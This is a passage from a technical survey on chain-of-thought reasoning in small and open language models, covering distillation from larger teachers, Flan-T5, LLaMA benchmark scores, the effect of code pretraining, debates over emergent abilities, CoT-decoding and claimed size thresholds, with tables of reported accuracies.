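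Some of the improvement came from question templates repeated from training. Many of the benchmarks reuse templates with new names and numbers, so a random split puts the same templates in both the training and test sets. When Ho and colleagues put each template in only one of the two sets, the largest student's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding and from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith, though both were still well above its scores before training.

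### The open students

Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models that anyone could download, three sizes each of GPT-2, T5 and Flan-T5. T5 is a family of base models from Google, and Flan-T5 is its instruction-tuned version. None had more than 0.8 billion parameters. These are some of the results.

| Student | Task | Trained on answers | Trained on one chain | Trained on several chains |
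|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | MultiArith | 11.7 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Shuffled objects | 33.8 | 38.7 | 57.3 |
| T5, 700 million | MultiArith | 13.9 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| T5, 700 million | Shuffled objects | 33.8 | 46.2 | 81.8 |
| Flan-T5, 700 million | MultiArith | 18.9 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| Flan-T5, 700 million | Shuffled objects | 33.8 | 55.1 | 89.3 |

On MultiArith, all three models scored lower when trained on one chain per question than when trained on answers alone, and they needed many chains per question to score higher. On the shuffled objects task, they scored at chance when trained on answers alone but above chance when trained on chains. That difference is less reliable than it looks, because the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, scored 94.2% after training on answers alone. Ho and colleagues used the same training settings for every open model and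 task, so some of the low scores may be due to unsuitable settings. They also report the best test accuracy from 20 passes over the data, which makes all the scores for open student models somewhat too high.

No open student model answered more than 5.6% of GSM8K problems correctly after training. The score of the 700-million-parameter Flan-T5 fell from 7.5% with worked examples in the prompt to 5.4% after training on the teacher model's chains of thought.

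Larger student models did better. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) reports that training on chains of thought from PaLM 540B raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's GSM8K score from 8.1% to 22.0%, while training on chains from GPT-3 raised it to 18.4%. Ho and colleagues likewise found that teacher models with higher scores produced better students.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) qualified that finding by training Qwen and Llama students of different sizes on chains from larger and smaller teachers. The larger students learned more from the larger teachers, while the smaller students did better with chains from the smaller ones. By then developers were also training small models on the much longer chains from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in 2025.

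### Flan-T5: chains as one kind of instruction

Students trained in this way learn one task at a time. Google's Flan-T5, from October 2022, was meant to be more general. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on instructions for a very large number of tasks, nine of which had chains of thought as the target output. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) write in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* that this work showed small models can learn to produce chains of thought if the chains are included as one type of instruction.

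The scores before and after instruction tuning fit this. With worked examples in the prompt, Ho and colleagues measured these accuracies for the versions with 700 million parameters:

| Benchmark | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| MultiArith | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| StrategyQA | 53.1 | 65.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.9 | 83.9 |

At 3 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found a larger difference on GSM8K, where T5 scored 0.7% and Flan-T5 scored 13.5%. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to recognise a question, choose among options and stop after answering, as well as to write steps. On CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5 scored 83.9% with steps and 84.0% when answering directly without examples, so the steps did not raise its score.

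In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the chains because they started from models that were already instruction-tuned. They trained the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5 on a further 1.84 million chains for 1,060 tasks, and both models got better at answering step by step on tasks outside the training data. The nine tasks with chains in Flan-T5's original training had evidently been too few to get the most out of models of this size.

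Flan-T5's chains did not reliably beat its direct answers. Fu and colleagues tested both on BIG-Bench Hard, about 6,500 questions from 23 language and logic tasks that earlier models had found difficult:

| Flan-T5 | Direct answering | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 24.2 | 25.9 | +1.7 |
| 760 million | 30.3 | 30.9 | +0.6 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 35.8 | −4.1 |
| 11 billion | 47.4 | 41.8 | −5.6 |

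Accuracy with chain-of-thought answers rose with model size, from 25.9% to 41.8%, but accuracy with direct answers rose faster. Flan-UL2's results on MMLU had followed the same pattern. By the end of 2022, an open model could write readable chains of thought for many kinds of task, but on many of them it would have scored higher by answering directly.

### What specialised students lost

Fu and colleagues argued that a small model has too little capacity to reason well about everything, but that training could concentrate that capacity on one skill. They used code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, to generate 40 solutions to each of the roughly 7,000 training questions in GSM8K. About 130,000 solutions passed the answer check, and the researchers used these to train Flan-T5 models.

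Fu and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens, instead of using only the token the teacher wrote, as in the method above. If the teacher gave "add" 70% and "subtract" 20%, the student was trained to do the same. The two models split text into tokens differently, so a program first had to align the two versions of every solution. Matching probabilities made training converge faster, but final accuracy was about the same as with plain next-token training.

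The results were as follows, in percent. BBH is BIG-Bench Hard.

| Flan-T5 | GSM8K | MultiArith | BBH, direct answering | BBH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, before | 3.0 | 7.0 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
| 250 million, after | 13.4 | 29.7 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 760 million, before | 6.9 | 13.0 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| 760 million, after | 20.2 | 38.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion, before | 13.5 | 24.0 | 39.9 | 35.8 |
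| 3 billion, after | 22.4 | 42.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 11 billion, before | 16.1 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| 11 billion, after | 27.1 | 63.0 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

A model with 760 million parameters solved a fifth of GSM8K, more than LaMDA had solved with 137 billion parameters and eight worked examples. The improvement carried over to MultiArith, which was not in the training data. However, the largest student model's score on SVAMP fell from 39.7% to 35.6%.

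The models lost nearly all their other abilities in this training. The 3-billion-parameter student's step-by-step accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to zero within the first 10,000 training examples, long before its mathematics stopped improving. Fu and colleagues read this as a trade of general ability for mathematical ability, which is probably partly right. But many of these tasks offer only a few options, so even guessing should score above zero. A score of exactly zero suggests that the students had also stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Nobody checked how much of the lost ability would have come back if the training had included some general instruction data.

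The format of the training data mattered too. If worked examples preceded each training question, the student learned to solve problems with or without examples in the prompt. A student trained without these examples got better at answering questions presented on their own but gradually lost the ability to use examples.

Instruction tuning beforehand helped only a little. Training on the 130,000 solutions raised the accuracy of the plain 3-billion-parameter T5 from 0.7% to 20.6% on the questions Fu and colleagues held out for validation, and that of Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of the same size, from 13.5% to 23.8%. Most of the ability to solve these problems step by step therefore came from the solutions.

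### LLaMA: open base models that needed no such training

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Meta had trained them only on public data, and for much longer than was usual for their size. The two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger on 1.4 trillion. None were fine-tuned on mathematics. The table compares the models' scores for one sampled answer per question with the scores listed in the paper for Google's PaLM.

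| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 17.8 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 50.9 | 10.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 33.0 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5 | 8.8 |

The paper also lists majority-vote scores, which are much higher, and later comparisons sometimes mix the two kinds of score. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the next generation, repeats the GSM8K scores for the 13- and 33-billion-parameter models and labels them as votes over a single sample, meaning that no voting took place.

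LLaMA-65B solved half of the GSM8K problems, about as many as the largest GPT-3 had with eight worked examples. No earlier open base model had come close. LLaMA-33B slightly outscored PaLM 62B, so the amount and quality of its training had made up for having about half as many parameters. Size still mattered a lot within the LLaMA family, where accuracy more than quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 that Fu and colleagues had specialised scored 27.1%, between LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B, but could do little besides arithmetic.

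Base models also kept improving without specialisation. Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters scored 42.2%, while the first LLaMA of similar size scored 35.6%. But longer training did not guarantee this ability in every family. MPT-7B, another open model of 2023, scored 6.8%.

Touvron and colleagues list no direct-answer scores for GSM8K, so the gain from CoT can't be calculated from their table. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, direct answering never scored above 20% on GSM8K, even with PaLM 540B and Codex, so it is very likely that the steps accounted for most of LLaMA-65B's 50.9%. The same inference can't be made for LLaMA-7B, because its 11.0% is within the range that direct answering reached in those tests.

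### Chain-of-Thought Hub

In spring 2023, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 models on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, the programming test HumanEval and the Chinese exam collection C-Eval. GPT-4 had the highest GSM8K score, at 92.0%. Six of the models were open (four LLaMA and two Flan-T5), and none of them scored higher than LLaMA-65B.

Their most hopeful finding for open models was that LLaMA-65B "performs closely to code-davinci-002", from which OpenAI had developed the models behind ChatGPT. They concluded that with the right further training it might match ChatGPT. The table supports the comparison on only one benchmark:

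| Benchmark | LLaMA-65B | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| MATH | 10.6 | 19.1 |
| HumanEval | 23.7 | 47.0 |

LLaMA-65B was clearly behind on the two mathematics tests and on programming. The two models were close only on MMLU, and LLaMA's score there comes from Touvron and colleagues, who measured direct answering, as is usual for that benchmark. The score therefore doesn't measure how well LLaMA does with chains of thought, although the project was meant to compare models by few-shot CoT.

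Mixed sources were a general weakness of the table. Fu, Ou and colleagues tested a model themselves only when they found no published score, as with five of the 16 GSM8K scores. The other 11 came from papers with their own prompts and scoring rules. At least one seems to have been copied incorrectly. The table gives PaLM with 64 billion parameters 52.4% on GSM8K, while the LLaMA paper lists 33.0% for PaLM 62B and 52.4% for Minerva 62B, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical texts.

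The project compared how often models reached the right answer and found that accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. It did not also have the models answer the same questions directly, so it could not measure how much any model gained from writing steps. Two models that both scored 60% with a chain of thought would rank equal in its table, even if one scored 15% without it and the other 55%.

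Chain-of-Thought Hub scored only final answers, so it could not show whether the steps were correct. Fu, Ou and colleagues argued that good steps and right answers usually go together. That assumption is reasonable for GSM8K but weaker for multiple-choice tests, where faulty steps more often lead to a right answer by luck.

### Does code in the training data produce the ability?

Public code from GitHub made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data, or about 63 billion tokens for the larger models, but Fu, Ou and colleagues guessed that LLaMA-65B trailed code-davinci-002 on GSM8K because Meta had not trained it on code. Their guess was based on a popular hypothesis about where chain-of-thought ability comes from. In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot had suggested in a blog post that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between two generations of GPT-3,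 including in step-by-step reasoning.

The idea is plausible because a program resembles a worked solution. It breaks a task into small operations in a fixed order, stores intermediate results under names and uses them many lines later. A model that learns to predict the next line of a program has to keep track of these results, and might do the same when solving a word problem.

Early support for the idea that training on code improves chain-of-thought reasoning came from comparing finished models. *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (2023) notes that Codex did better at arithmetic reasoning than a GPT-3 of the same size. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Codex also gained more from chains of thought on GSM8K. But OpenAI published little about how the two models differed, and code was surely not the only difference. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their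 Capabilities* (2025) cites another pair, noting that code-davinci-002 is consistently better with chains of thought than text-davinci-002. This pair is worse evidence because OpenAI built the GPT-3.5 family, including text-davinci-002, on code-davinci-002, so both models had been trained on code. The survey calls the source of the ability "less clear and still elusive".

A fairer test is to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on code. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on Chinese text and Python code and compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained without the code.

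| Test | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| Chinese legal exam | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 |

The model with code did better on every test, but mostly by small margins. All the logic scores in the paper are multiples of 1/22, so that test apparently had 22 questions and the model with code answered one more correctly. Code in the instruction-tuning data had mixed effects on these four tests and clearly helped only with programming.

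Ma and colleagues also ran a chain-of-thought experiment in which they put a finished chain into the prompt and the model only had to choose an answer. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 45.9% to 68.8% for the model without code and from 46.1% to 70.3% for the model with it. On analogies, accuracy rose by 37.3 and 36.7 points, respectively. The two models therefore used the reasoning they were given about equally well, but the experiment did not test whether either could write its own.

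Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, add that the comparison was not well controlled. The model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on about 26.5 billion, and their designs differed slightly. Some of the advantage may come from more training.

Their own study controlled for this. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of English web text and code, five times for each mixture. In one series, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and code made up 0% to 90% of them, so more code meant less English. In the other, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of English plus added code, which made up as much as half of the total. To check the effect of more data, they also trained models with extra English in place of the code.

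Adding code to the training data improved models' accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic, and the effect grew with the number of digits. When code replaced English, accuracy peaked with code at 40% to 50% of the data and then declined. Code also helped models translate sentences into a logical notation, including sentences with structures in unfamiliar positions. It made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge and at working out what a speaker implied.

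Code in the training data made results more uneven across tasks. Petty and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy against the share of code for each non-programming task in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. For the multiple-choice tasks, with the amount of training data held fixed, the slopes varied more than chance would explain and the top quarter of slopes was higher than chance would explain, but the average slope was not significantly different from chance. According to Petty and colleagues, a parallel study by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues, using models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters, came to similar conclusions and found worse performance on natural-language tasks when code exceeded 25% of the data.

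This is good evidence that code helps with some of the skills that a chain of thought uses, especially arithmetic. It is not evidence about the chains themselves, because Petty and colleagues never asked their models to write steps, and models of that size could hardly have done so when prompted. A direct test would compare the CoT gain of models that differ only in their share of code, at a size where prompting works, but this would take a lot of compute. Recent work has moved to fine-tuning, which takes less. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), for example, trains existing models from five families on code with its spacing removed, its comments shuffled or its content rewritten as pseudocode, to separate the properties that might matter. Such models have usually seen a lot of code already, which limits what these experiments can show about the effect of first training on it.

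The T5 students are evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, that a model needs code to reason in steps. Google trained T5 on C4, web text filtered to remove most pages that looked like code. The 3-billion-parameter version still learned to solve a fifth of GSM8K problems from written solutions. The student needed only these solutions, though its teacher had trained on code, which may have improved them.

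## 2023 to 2025: is there a minimum model size?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that chains of thought begin to help at about 100 billion parameters, but by spring 2023 much smaller open models were solving school maths problems step by step. Researchers then began to ask whether there was a fixed minimum size, and whether the sudden improvement at that size came partly from how benchmarks score answers.

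### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that accuracy can jump even when a model improves smoothly. They assumed that larger models predict single tokens a little better than smaller ones, with no sudden change at any size. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with c positive and α negative, the probability of getting one token right is

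p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

An answer of L tokens counts as correct only if every token is right, so

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

As models grow, p rises gradually, but for a long answer p^L stays near zero until p is close to 1, and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but the formula's curves look much like the published jumps.

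The same calculation works for a chain of thought if one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Chance that each step is right | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64 | 33 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 59 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 77 | 60 |

Raising the reliability of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 makes accuracy more than five times as high on ten-step problems but increases it by less than 50% on two-step problems.

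The CoT gain can even change from negative to positive this way. Suppose direct answering solves 15% of the ten-step problems at all three levels of reliability. The gain is then −4 points for the weakest model, +20 for the next and +45 for the strongest. A researcher who saw only these gains might conclude that the ability to reason in steps had appeared between the first and second models, although each step had become only somewhat more reliable.

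Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to get the correct answer, and the improvement became smooth. A test with a few hundred questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero, and adding more questions showed that the small models were slightly better than chance.

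"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the entries. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. In image recognition, where nobody had reported sudden abilities, the paper produced one by counting a network as successful only when it classified every image in a set correctly.

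None of these experiments involved chains of thought, since the GPT-3 models answered the sums directly. Schaeffer and colleagues also said they were not ruling out real emergent abilities, only arguing that some reported ones came from the choice of measure.

### Jumps that survive smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they gave the correct answer a higher probability even while their accuracy stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string of tokens.

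Other researchers doubted that the smoother measures capture the ability being tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that token edit distance rewards answers that merely look similar to the correct one. If the correct sum is 4,237 and each digit is a token, then 4,238 and 9,237 are both one edit away, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance on a word-unscrambling task was only weakly related to how often models got the word right.

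The survey also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to count jumps on BIG-bench. This "emergence score" divides the total rise in performance by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models, from smallest to largest, score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is below their threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

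*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives better evidence for real jumps. It compared models trained to do addition with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's random choices. The results fell into two clusters, which remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary range.

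These studies show that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every jump, but they did not test chains of thought. The scoring objection is particularly strong for chains of thought, because a benchmark such as GSM8K scores only the last line of a long answer. The dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. It makes little practical difference to anyone choosing a model, because a model that gets 80% of its steps right will fail most ten-step problems, whether or not a slightly larger model seems to make a sudden jump.

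### Pretraining loss as a better guide than size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, kept the idea of a threshold but measured it in pretraining loss instead of parameters. Pretraining loss is the next-token loss that distillation also lowers, averaged over the pretraining text. A lower loss means better prediction, and a model can reach it by having more parameters or by training on more text.

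In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, accuracy rose steadily from the start. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, MMLU and the Chinese exam collection C-Eval), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The GSM8K prompts included worked solutions, so this result covers few-shot CoT.

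Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes had about the same accuracy when their loss was the same, but not when they were trained with the same amount of computing power.

Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks. The 6-billion-parameter models among them were trained on at most 250 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount used for the main model of that size, so having 6 billion parameters was not enough by itself.

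Du and colleagues also derived the size threshold that earlier researchers had observed. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants, with α now positive. If an ability appears once the loss is below η, the model needs

N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

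parameters. A family of models that all train on the same amount of text will therefore seem to have a minimum size. Training on more text lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. This would help explain why LLaMA-33B did about as well on GSM8K as PaLM 62B.

The value 2.2 applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so nobody can use another open model's loss to tell whether it will benefit from a chain of thought. Du and colleagues found that LLaMA models of different sizes mostly followed a common curve, but their comparison covered six question-answering and commonsense tasks, without GSM8K. They also note that instruction tuning can raise scores on GSM8K and MMLU, so loss at the end of pretraining isn't enough to predict what a finished model can do.

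To answer the scoring objection, Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous measures: the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Both showed a threshold at about the same loss. The Brier score did improve earlier, but a model can improve it without learning any answers. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. Du and colleagues therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as progress. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth Brier curves mostly show models approaching this baseline.

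This is a good reply for multiple-choice tests. But for GSM8K, Du and colleagues used only exact matching, so the individual steps may have been improving well before any final answers were correct.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives some independent support. Its models learned to recall and continue sequences given earlier in the input, and the larger ones needed fewer training examples to do so. However, each ability appeared at almost the same loss in every model except the one labelled "tiny", where one of the abilities appeared at a different loss.

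### One correct answer in 256 attempts

Low accuracy can also mean that a model is able to solve a problem but rarely does. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024). They sampled 256 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. For MATH, they used 500 of the test problems.

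| Benchmark | Accuracy with one answer | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5 | 97.7 |
| MATH | 7.9 | 72.0 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the model already had strong mathematical abilities and that its main problem was instability. They pointed out that the model's pass@256 was higher than GPT-4's published scores of 92.0% and 42.5%. But pass@256 counts a question as correct if any of 256 attempts is correct, and GPT-4's scores were not measured that way.

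Luck may also have contributed to the MATH result. Even if faulty reasoning produces the right answer to a question in only 1% of samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples will be correct. Li and colleagues did not report how many of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. This is less of a concern for the GSM8K result, because about half of all samples were correct.

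Another problem is that Li and colleagues tested the model only after fine-tuning it on 7,500 worked problems. They assumed that fine-tuning does not add ability, which is doubtful because training on solutions had raised a plain T5 model's accuracy on similar problems from under 1% to about 20%. In Li and colleagues' own tests, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.7% with 940 real training questions to 50.2% with 7,500. The experiment therefore shows more about what a 7-billion-parameter model can do after modest training than about what it had learned before.

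They then had GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, write new problems and solutions. Llama-2 7B reached 82.6% on GSM8K with a single answer per problem after training on 960,000 of these, and 40.6% on MATH after training on 480,000 modelled on that benchmark. As they added data, pass@256 changed little while the share of correct samples rose strongly. They took this as evidence that training mainly made existing ability more reliable, although pass@256 on GSM8K had almost no room left to rise. The same argument came up again in 2025 about reinforcement learning.

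Li and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of single steps. They grouped the GSM8K questions by the number of steps in the reference solution and, using the formula from the ten-step example above, found the step accuracy that best fitted the results. The last column below shows what each estimate implies for a ten-step problem.

| Training problems | Estimated accuracy per step | Implied accuracy over ten steps |
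|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9 | 9 |
| 120,000 | 89.7 | 34 |
| 960,000 | 94.2 | 55 |

All three rows describe a model with 7 billion parameters. More training data alone moved it through the range where accuracy on long problems seems to rise sharply. The formula is only approximate. When Li and colleagues fitted it to the shorter problems, it overestimated the model's accuracy on the longer ones. They suspected that the training data had too few long solutions. Increasing the proportion of long solutions improved accuracy on harder problems and left it almost unchanged on easier ones.

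### CoT-decoding

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for chains of thought in base models without any fine-tuning, worked examples or instruction to reason. A model that always takes the most likely token usually starts with the answer. Their method, CoT-decoding, makes it start in other ways:

1. Give the model the question in the form "Q: … A:" and list the ten most likely first tokens of its reply.
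2. Continue from each of the ten, taking the most likely token at every later point. This gives ten complete replies.
3. Find the final answer in each reply, for instance the last number.
4. For each token of that answer, subtract the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one. The average of these differences is the model's confidence in the answer.
5. Keep the reply with the highest confidence. In a variant, add up the confidence of all replies that share an answer and keep the answer with the largest total.

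In one example, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of the full price. The most likely reply from Google's PaLM-2 Large was $60, with a confidence of 0.029. The reply that began with the tenth most likely token calculated the full price of $80, subtracted the $16 discount and reached the correct $64, with a confidence of 0.994. Most of the other replies also gave $60, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

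Among replies to 100 GSM8K questions, Wang and Zhou read those with the highest confidence in the answer and found that 88% contained a chain of thought. Choosing replies by this confidence gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% from taking the most likely token each time and 37% from choosing the reply with the highest overall probability.

On the full GSM8K test, the results for PaLM-2 Large and the open-weight Mistral-7B were as follows. Every method except the first and fourth used ten replies per question.

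| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token, no prompt to reason | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote, no prompt to reason | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT-decoding, no prompt to reason | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Majority vote with zero-shot CoT | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| CoT-decoding with zero-shot CoT, confidence added up | 48.4 | 87.0 |

Ordinary random sampling did little without a prompt, because the model still nearly always began with a direct answer. For Mistral-7B, changing only the first token raised accuracy by 15.2 points. This supports the claim that an open base model had some step-by-step ability before anyone fine-tuned it for the purpose, and it is better evidence than Li and colleagues' experiment. The model still failed on three quarters of the problems, and part of the 15.2-point gain came from choosing among ten replies rather than from CoT.

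Wang and Zhou found that PaLM-2 Large could produce correct hidden chains for problems with one or two steps but struggled with three or more. On the puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up, CoT-decoding raised its accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of which side was up. In long arithmetic expressions, it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. On such tasks, worked examples in the prompt seemed to teach the model a procedure it did not otherwise use.

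### A claimed threshold of 1.6 billion parameters

Hsiao and Dutta (2025) proposed the lowest threshold, about 1.6 billion parameters, in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*. They tested 23 open models with 117 million to 9 billion parameters and concluded that reasoning improves markedly above that threshold. The models came from six families: GPT-2, SmolLM2, OpenELM, TinyLlama, StableLM 2 and Google's Gemma 2.

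On CommonsenseQA, each model saw seven worked examples and then one of 1,221 questions. Accuracy ranged from 4.18% for the smallest GPT-2 to 75.92% for the largest Gemma 2. The threshold rests mainly on two models in between:

| | GPT-2 XL | StableLM 2 1.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.54 billion | 1.64 billion |
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 19.57 | 43.00 |
| Training data | 40 GB of text from web pages | several large web collections, code and mathematical texts |
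| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

GPT-2 XL scored no better than guessing among the five options per question. StableLM 2 scored more than twice as high with only 7% more parameters, but the models differ far more in their training. GPT-2 is from 2019, while StableLM 2 is from 2024 and was trained partly on RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. Given the results of Du and colleagues, a large difference in accuracy between these two models is unsurprising and can be explained without a size threshold. Hsiao and Dutta also note that the OpenELM family does not fit the pattern, although it includes models with 3 billion parameters.

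Unreadable answers also distort the scores. The scoring program looked for a letter after the words "So the answer is (" and counted a reply without one as wrong. Four models each gave more than 200 such replies: the smallest GPT-2, two small instruction-tuned OpenELM models and StableLM 2 1.6B. Hsiao and Dutta read this as a weakness of models below the threshold, but they use StableLM 2 to mark the threshold's upper side. StableLM 2's score of 43.00% corresponds to 525 correct answers, so more than half of its readable answers were correct. The smallest GPT-2 scored 4.18%, far below chance, which suggests that most of its replies had no readable answer.

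The study did not test direct answering, so it can't show whether chains of thought helped any of these models. CommonsenseQA is also a poor benchmark for testing this, since chains had lowered the scores of GPT-3 and Codex on it.

### Proofs about invented creatures

Hsiao and Dutta's second test is more informative because it scored the steps themselves. The models had to write short proofs about invented creatures, so they could not rely on remembered facts. In one problem, sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus, and the model had to prove that Wren is transparent. A program compared each proof with a reference proof. The test had 100 problems for each of six rules of logic.

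Three of the rules need little more than restating a premise, such as concluding from "Max is a hot impus" that Max is an impus. All the models scored above 95% on these. On the rule in the Wren example, even SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters got 68%.

The two hardest rules need longer proofs. In a proof by cases, the model must show that a conclusion follows from each of two possibilities. In a proof by contradiction, it must assume the opposite of the conclusion and derive something false. For proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta saw a gap in scores between 0.8 and 1.1 billion parameters, where the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 0% and the instruction-tuned OpenELM-1.1B scored 53%. For proof by contradiction, they saw the gap between GPT-2 XL, which scored 0%, and the instruction-tuned StableLM 2, which scored 22%.

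Their scores for smaller models show that size doesn't explain either gap. OpenELM-270M, with about a third as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that scored 0%, got 41% of the proofs by cases right, and SmolLM2-135M got 19%. On proof by contradiction, the instruction-tuned OpenELM-270M scored 11%, though it is less than a fifth the size of GPT-2 XL. The zeros reflect a weakness of GPT-2, but they may be partly due to the test, because GPT-2's short input limit left room for only three worked examples, while the other models had eight.

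Hsiao and Dutta also compared the attention scores of the smallest GPT-2 and the largest Gemma 2 on the Wren problem. These scores indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when producing the next one. GPT-2 ended its proof by repeating that Wren is a sterpus, while Gemma reached the right conclusion and gave a high score to the word "transparent". The comparison covers two very different models on a single proof, so it can't establish why small models fail.

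### Fine-tuning below the threshold

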